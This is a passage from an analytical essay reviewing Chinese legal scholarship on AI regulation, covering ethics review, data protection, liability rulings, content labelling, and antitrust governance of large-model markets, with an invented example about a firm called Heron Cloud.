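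### Ethics review, data and transparency

Chen wants independent ethics reviews whose strictness depends on the risk, because companies have less reason to take self-assessments seriously. Reviewers would look at where a system's data comes from, how it runs and what it produces. The *Laws* article calls on China to speed up work on such a system and cites an April 2023 draft regulation. The final regulation took effect in December 2023, nine months before the article appeared. It already requires a second, expert review for some sensitive projects, including models that can mobilise the public.

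He proposes graded protection for data. Officials would classify data by whom it concerns (a person, a company or the government), how much it has been processed, and what rights are attached to it, and then protect it accordingly. Chinese rules bar apps from collecting personal information merely to improve a service or develop a product, which protects privacy but also limits what developers can train on. Chen and Chen treat this as the hardest case, setting out both sides and leaving the question open.

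They think demanding more algorithmic transparency isn't feasible, because models become harder to explain as they grow, and too much disclosure would weaken the incentive to innovate. They suggest a national industry committee to help regulators with registration and audits. Their technical argument applies to explaining why a model gave a particular answer, but a company can disclose what a model was trained on and how it performed in tests, however large the model is. Chen's own answer to the copyright problem depends on such disclosure. He would let authors ask companies not to collect their work, which they can do only if they know who is collecting it.

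He also favours a regulatory sandbox, an idea from financial regulation in which selected companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch. This suits his view that nobody yet knows enough to set permanent rules. Sun and Yusufu still recommended sandboxes for AI in April 2026.

### What the reviewers said

*Laws* published the comments of the article's three anonymous reviewers. One asked for no particular changes and another for minor ones, but Reviewer 1 objected that the article claimed to be about artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and reason across any task as a human can) but mostly discussed generative AI. The reviewer also asked for more on safe harbor and fault, and for a discussion of risk classes that drew on actual legislation.

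Chen and Chen replied that they had added explanations to stress their focus on general intelligence and had checked the text for confusion between the two terms. They said they had also expanded the passage on safe harbor and added material on the EU's AI Act.

The final text doesn't resolve the main objection. It now says that general intelligence is not yet a mature product and that the argument will extend from generative AI to general intelligence. But the chapter on dangers is still called "Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technology", and the abstract still names ChatGPT as representative of the general-intelligence industry. The revision also dropped a sentence from Chen and Chen's July version, which warned that people might struggle to control increasingly general AI. The reply on liability is better because the article explains when a provider should be exempt,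 though it doesn't explain what taking proper care would involve. The article summarises the European scheme of risk classes but doesn't propose one for China.

Some small corrections in the revised article were also wrong. A reviewer wanted a source for the claim that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and the revision cited one dated 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out. Reviewer 1 asked for a check on the date of a Politburo session on AI. The revision changed it from 27 October 2023 to 31 October 2023, but the session took place on 31 October 2018. The journal accepted the article two days after receiving the revision.

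### Chinese law since then

China has kept adjusting its rules, as the Beijing lawyer Liang Ding describes in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), but it has not replaced them with a single AI law. Chen and Chen noted that such a law was on the government's legislative plan for 2023. As late as June 2026, *中國人工智能立法*, an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reported only that China had committed to moving the drafting forward.

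The closest match to Chen's proposals is a court ruling. In January 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), in *人工智能月刊*, listed China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", or invented answer. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised compensation if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. It treated generative AI as a service, not a product, and so required him to show fault. Chen had recommended fault-based liability, but so had others, and nothing connects the ruling to him. The plaintiff was also the chatbot's user, so the case doesn't settle what happens to someone like the rival in the noodle-shop example.

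The same digest lists an appeal hearing in the first Chinese case in which an AI provider received a criminal sentence over obscene content. Chen also wanted providers to be directly liable for obscenity, but he was writing about liability in general and did not call for prison.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, with a new provision that supports AI development while calling for ethical rules and risk monitoring. According to Cao (2026), in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, the Communist Party also recommended ethical guidelines and security measures in science and technology for the five-year plan that began the same year. Chen's support for ethics review and for balancing development with security fits both, but the wording is so general that most Chinese writers on AI could say the same.

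Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content much more thoroughly, which is the change ordinary users are most likely to notice. In February 2026 the internet regulator was cracking down on false information that lacked such labels. Neither paper contributed to the labelling requirement. Chen had described the problem when he wrote about the prize-winning photograph, but he did not propose labels.

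## Competition in the market for large AI models

Chen combines his work on antitrust and AI in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, an article he wrote with Dong Siyan, a doctoral student at Nankai and a research assistant at his centre. Chen and Dong (2025) ask how China should govern competition among general-purpose large models. They compare these models to electricity, which took a long time and a lot of money to develop but which any industry could use cheaply once the grid existed. In their comparison, OpenAI invented the product and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it affordable.

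Chen had already made part of the economic argument in English. Chen and Chen noted that a large model needs a huge upfront investment but, once trained, can easily beat smaller, specialised models. In his paper on the Interim Measures, Chen added that the cost of training keeps newcomers out, rather than a lack of know-how. The Transformer architecture, the design behind most large models, is public, but few companies can pay for the training. He concluded that the whole AI market was "just a stage for tech giants". DeepSeek's success has since made that conclusion look too sweeping, and the article with Dong is more careful.

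### Too much competition and too little

Chen and Dong think the market suffers from "low-level competition" and "structural monopoly" at the same time. This sounds contradictory, but the two problems occur in different parts of the industry. Many companies sell nearly identical applications, such as customer-service bots and tools for writing advertisements, while a few control the chips, cloud computing, data and skilled staff that the others need. Chen and Dong divide the industry into three layers and find eight harms:

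| Layer | Harm | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Control of data | A Shanghai antitrust penalty against a seller of bond-market data |
| Infrastructure | Control of computing power | Nvidia and other leading suppliers hold nearly 90 per cent of the world market for AI chips |
| Models | Collusion through algorithms | No case; pricing models could learn from past prices to move together |
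| Models | Unfair prices or terms for access | No case; a model's owner could squeeze the developers who build on it |
| Models | Misuse of patents and open-source licences | No case; a company could open its model to attract developers, then close it |
| Models | Hoarding of talent | Microsoft's hiring of the core team of Inflection AI, a start-up |
| Applications | Tying an AI application to another product | No named case; a company could preinstall its application on its own devices |
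| Applications | Lookalike products | Most Chinese models share the Transformer design and similar training |

Only two of the eight rest on a named case, and neither shows a company abusing power over large models. In the Shanghai case, Ningbo Senpu had the exclusive right to sell a broker's real-time bond data and made customers spend at least 700,000 yuan. This answers Chen and Liu's doubt that anyone can monopolise data, because Senpu could do so through its exclusive right to sell the data, even if others held copies. But a bond trader may have no substitute for today's prices, whereas a language model can learn from many different texts.

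Chen and Dong mention that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, but not that it cleared Microsoft in September 2024, six months before they submitted their article. The CMA did treat the hiring as a merger, which supports Chen and Dong's underlying worry that a company can absorb a rival without buying it.

The evidence on computing power is stronger. Wang Lei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, adds a newer figure in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管* (2026): three American companies held more than 60 per cent of the world cloud market in early 2026. But this is a world share, and Chen and Dong give none for China's own cloud market. Their main Chinese figure suggests that computing power is not scarce there. In July 2024 the country's 87 monitored AI computing centres used, on average, only about 30 per cent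 of their capacity. Chen and Dong blame local governments for competing to subsidise computing power. They don't explain how it can be scarce when so much of it is unused, though the idle machines may be too slow or too scattered to train a large model.

(They also list PyTorch and MindSpore among the main large models. Both are software toolkits for building models.)

Their best point is that a company working at several layers at once might use the combination to shut out rivals, even if it doesn't dominate any one market. Nvidia, for example, sells chips and also the software that developers use to run AI on them, and Google uses its Gemini models to strengthen its search and cloud businesses. Antitrust law handles such cases badly because it normally depends on finding dominance in one defined market. Chen and Chen raised the same concern in 2024 and wanted regulators to watch the markets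 for chips, cloud computing and applications.

### The remedies

Chen and Dong would start with China's existing tools. They would keep the Anti-Monopoly Law but rely less on market share, and ask whether a model is an essential facility. Chen and Liu had thought data could hardly qualify as one. In merger cases, officials would also consider who controls data and computing power. Companies could defend a merger by promising to publish their core algorithms or open their programming interfaces to others.

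They extend Chen's criticism of turnover thresholds to mergers involving free open-source models, but don't mention that the regulator can demand a filing for deals below those thresholds. Slaughter and May found that the risk of such a demand rose markedly in sensitive sectors in the year to February 2026.

For prevention, Chen and Dong look to Britain, where a law in force since January 2025 lets the Competition and Markets Authority investigate whether a digital company has substantial and entrenched market power. They suggest that China begin with market studies of data and computing power. They also want officials to monitor companies in real time for prices that move together and for technology that becomes too similar. Monitoring prices is reasonable, but the check for similar technology would constantly flag companies, since Chen and Dong say that most Chinese models already share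 the same basic design.

Chen and Dong draw the boundary between antitrust and sector regulation according to whether a company supplies infrastructure, models or applications. Applications are fairly competitive, so their suppliers would have no special duties. Sector regulators could impose duties on infrastructure and model suppliers only where a structural monopoly exists. A dominant model maker might then have to open some of its code or data. Chen and Dong reject a general duty to do so, because companies build models to make money and would invest less if they had to give them away.

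The two kinds of regulator may also conflict, for example when an antitrust authority wants a company to share data that a security regulator wants it to keep inside China. Chen and Dong call for cooperation but don't say whose order would prevail. They also misapply the 1984 break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, after which research spending at its Bell Labs fell. They use it to show that sector regulation can harm innovation, but the break-up settled an antitrust case, so it shows a risk of antitrust enforcement instead.

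Chen and Dong's proposals on industrial policy are the most practical. Chinese agencies are supposed to check whether their policies distort competition, and they mostly do this themselves. Chen and Dong want the market regulator to join the review, with small companies and research institutes helping to supervise it. They also want to prevent subsidies for computing power from being concentrated in a few companies or regions. This would address the one problem for which they have good evidence from China. Finally, they want industry standards for connecting software to models. One reason for such standards is that, according to an OECD policy brief on AI markets, the expected economic gains from AI depend partly on users being able to switch cheaply to a better product.

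Patents and copyright get less attention. Chen and Chen accept that intellectual property is a lawful monopoly and would apply antitrust law only when the owner abuses it to exclude competitors. Almost any competition lawyer would agree, but abuse is hard to recognise. Neither they nor Chen and Dong offer a test for it, although in 2018 Chen Bing had backed a usable one for drug-patent deals.

China already has a competition rule written for AI. Article 4(3) of the Interim Measures bars providers and users of generative AI from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to engage in monopoly or unfair competition. An "advantage" can be much less than dominance, but the rule doesn't define monopoly or unfair competition, so officials must still rely on the two competition statutes. The penalty clause also mostly refers to other laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can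 warn or criticise a provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Chen and Dong criticise the Interim Measures for banning such conduct only in principle, without listing forbidden acts or setting levels of risk. This criticism is sounder than their praise elsewhere in the article, where they call the same measures a good example of antitrust and sector regulation working together.

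### An invented example

Suppose a fictional company, Heron Cloud, rents out 60 per cent of the computing power available for training AI in China and also sells its own large model. Three smaller developers train competing models on its machines. Heron raises the price it charges them by 40 per cent and delays their work until its own is finished.

Chen and Dong would have had the regulator study the market before any of this happened. The study would have shown how much the developers depended on Heron, but Heron would not yet have had any special duties.

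Once Heron raises prices, the remedy is an ordinary case for abuse of dominance. The Anti-Monopoly Law presumes that a company with half the market is dominant, though Heron could dispute how the regulator defined the market. A dominant company may not charge unfairly high prices, or treat equivalent customers differently without good reason. Heron would reply that chips are expensive and that its own model division isn't a customer. The developers would have a better case if Heron were renting the same machines to a film studio at the old price.

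If Heron refused to serve them at all, they could argue that its machines were an essential facility. Yin Jiguo, a law professor at South China University of Technology, writes in *论人工智能时代反垄断法必需设施理论的适用* (2025) that this depends on whether rivals have a workable alternative and whether legal or economic obstacles stop them from building one. The claim would probably fail if a public computing centre had suitable chips and spare capacity.

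If Heron tried to buy one of the developers, the regulator could block the deal or attach conditions. It has attached conditions to a computing hardware deal before, Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. According to Wang, the regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken those conditions and the Anti-Monopoly Law.

Sector regulation would come last, if ordinary enforcement had failed to loosen Heron's hold on the market. Officials could then require Heron to serve competitors on equal terms. Chen and Dong propose opening code and data. Equal access to computing power would extend their proposal, but it follows from their reasoning. Article 4(3) would help little because it applies to Heron as the provider of a public chatbot, and renting out machines is not a generative AI service.

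The best argument for acting earlier is that an abuse case can take years, while a small developer may run out of money in months.

### Prevention and caution

Chen and Dong want regulation that prevents harm but is tolerant of a young industry. These aims are compatible if prevention means finding out what is happening in the market. A market study takes companies some time and paperwork, and a regulator that finds nothing wrong can stop there. An order to share a model or its data can't be fully reversed, because competitors keep what they learned from it.

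It is hard to know when regulators should move from studying a company to giving it orders. Chen and Dong set no market share or length of time that would trigger the change. The special duties they propose would begin once a company was dominant, but they also argue that the usual way of establishing dominance doesn't work for large models. The essential-facility test doesn't solve this problem, because deciding whether rivals have an alternative is close to deciding what belongs in the market.

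Wang is more inclined to wait. He argues that even healthy competition carries some risk of monopoly, so the risk alone doesn't justify intervention, and he wants "moderate prevention" instead of trying to rule monopoly out. A regulator would normally send a reminder, then call the company in for a talk, and investigate and punish it if that failed. Large companies would also police themselves through internal antitrust committees. This approach suits a company that has made an honest mistake, but Heron profits from its conduct, and a committee that it pays would have little reason to object.

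*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, makes a stronger case for restraint. It argues that data is not currently a barrier because developers can get training data free or buy it, and that fear of monopoly may lead to overregulation. Wang's own evidence partly supports this. Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit 60 million dollars a year for data, which shows that data is for sale, though at a price new developers could hardly afford.

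Wu Zhenguo, a former head of one of the market regulator's antitrust bureaus, wants faster action. MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount* (2026) reports his call for AI guidelines to counter control of data, lock-in through algorithms and closed-source ecosystems. Guidelines are a mild form of early action because they clarify the limits for companies without forcing anyone to share anything. They would also supply the list of forbidden conduct that Chen and Dong found missing. Guidelines and market studies are the best part of the case for moving early.

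The regulator took a step in this direction in February 2026, when it issued antitrust compliance guidelines for online platforms. According to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026), the guidelines list eight risky practices, including collusion through algorithms, forced exclusivity and selling below cost. But they define a platform as a business through which other parties deal with each other, so Heron's rental business would probably fall outside them. Merits & Tree noted that the regulator also published five model cases of unfair competition in AI that month, which fits Chen and Dong's view that unfair competition is the more common problem in applications.

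### Cheap Chinese models

The market has changed considerably since Chen and Dong wrote. Chinese companies now offer many capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhang Lunke and Chen Shuyuan (2026), analysts at Guosen Securities, report in *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势* that by 7 April, developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, had used Chinese models more than American ones for five consecutive weeks. They also find that Chinese companies will sell at close to cost to gain customers.

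The two analysts doubt that a large user base gives a model maker much of a lead, because feedback from people is now worth less than automatic checking. Wang, by contrast, believes that more users produce more feedback, which improves the model and attracts still more users. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and they can switch models more easily than most. Still, heavy use of rival models at near-cost prices is hard to reconcile with a monopoly in models.

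Chen and Dong's case is weaker at the model layer because a developer refused by one company can download another company's model. They also describe a company that opens its model and later closes it, but this is less alarming because the company can't take back copies people already have. It can still keep the next version to itself, however, and old models quickly become outdated.

The case for structural monopoly in computing power has held up much better. Küsters and Kullas find in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026) that the use of open-source models has risen dramatically but computing power is still the most significant bottleneck. Even a free model needs computing power, so Heron's three customers would still need Heron. Part of China's shortage also comes from American export controls on chips, which no Chinese antitrust authority can lift. Chen and Dong recognise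 this dependence and call for more international cooperation, but their call is unlikely to persuade the US government.

If officials judged AI developers by Chen's average-cost test for predatory subsidies, they could punish an efficient developer for the low prices that have made the market for models more competitive.
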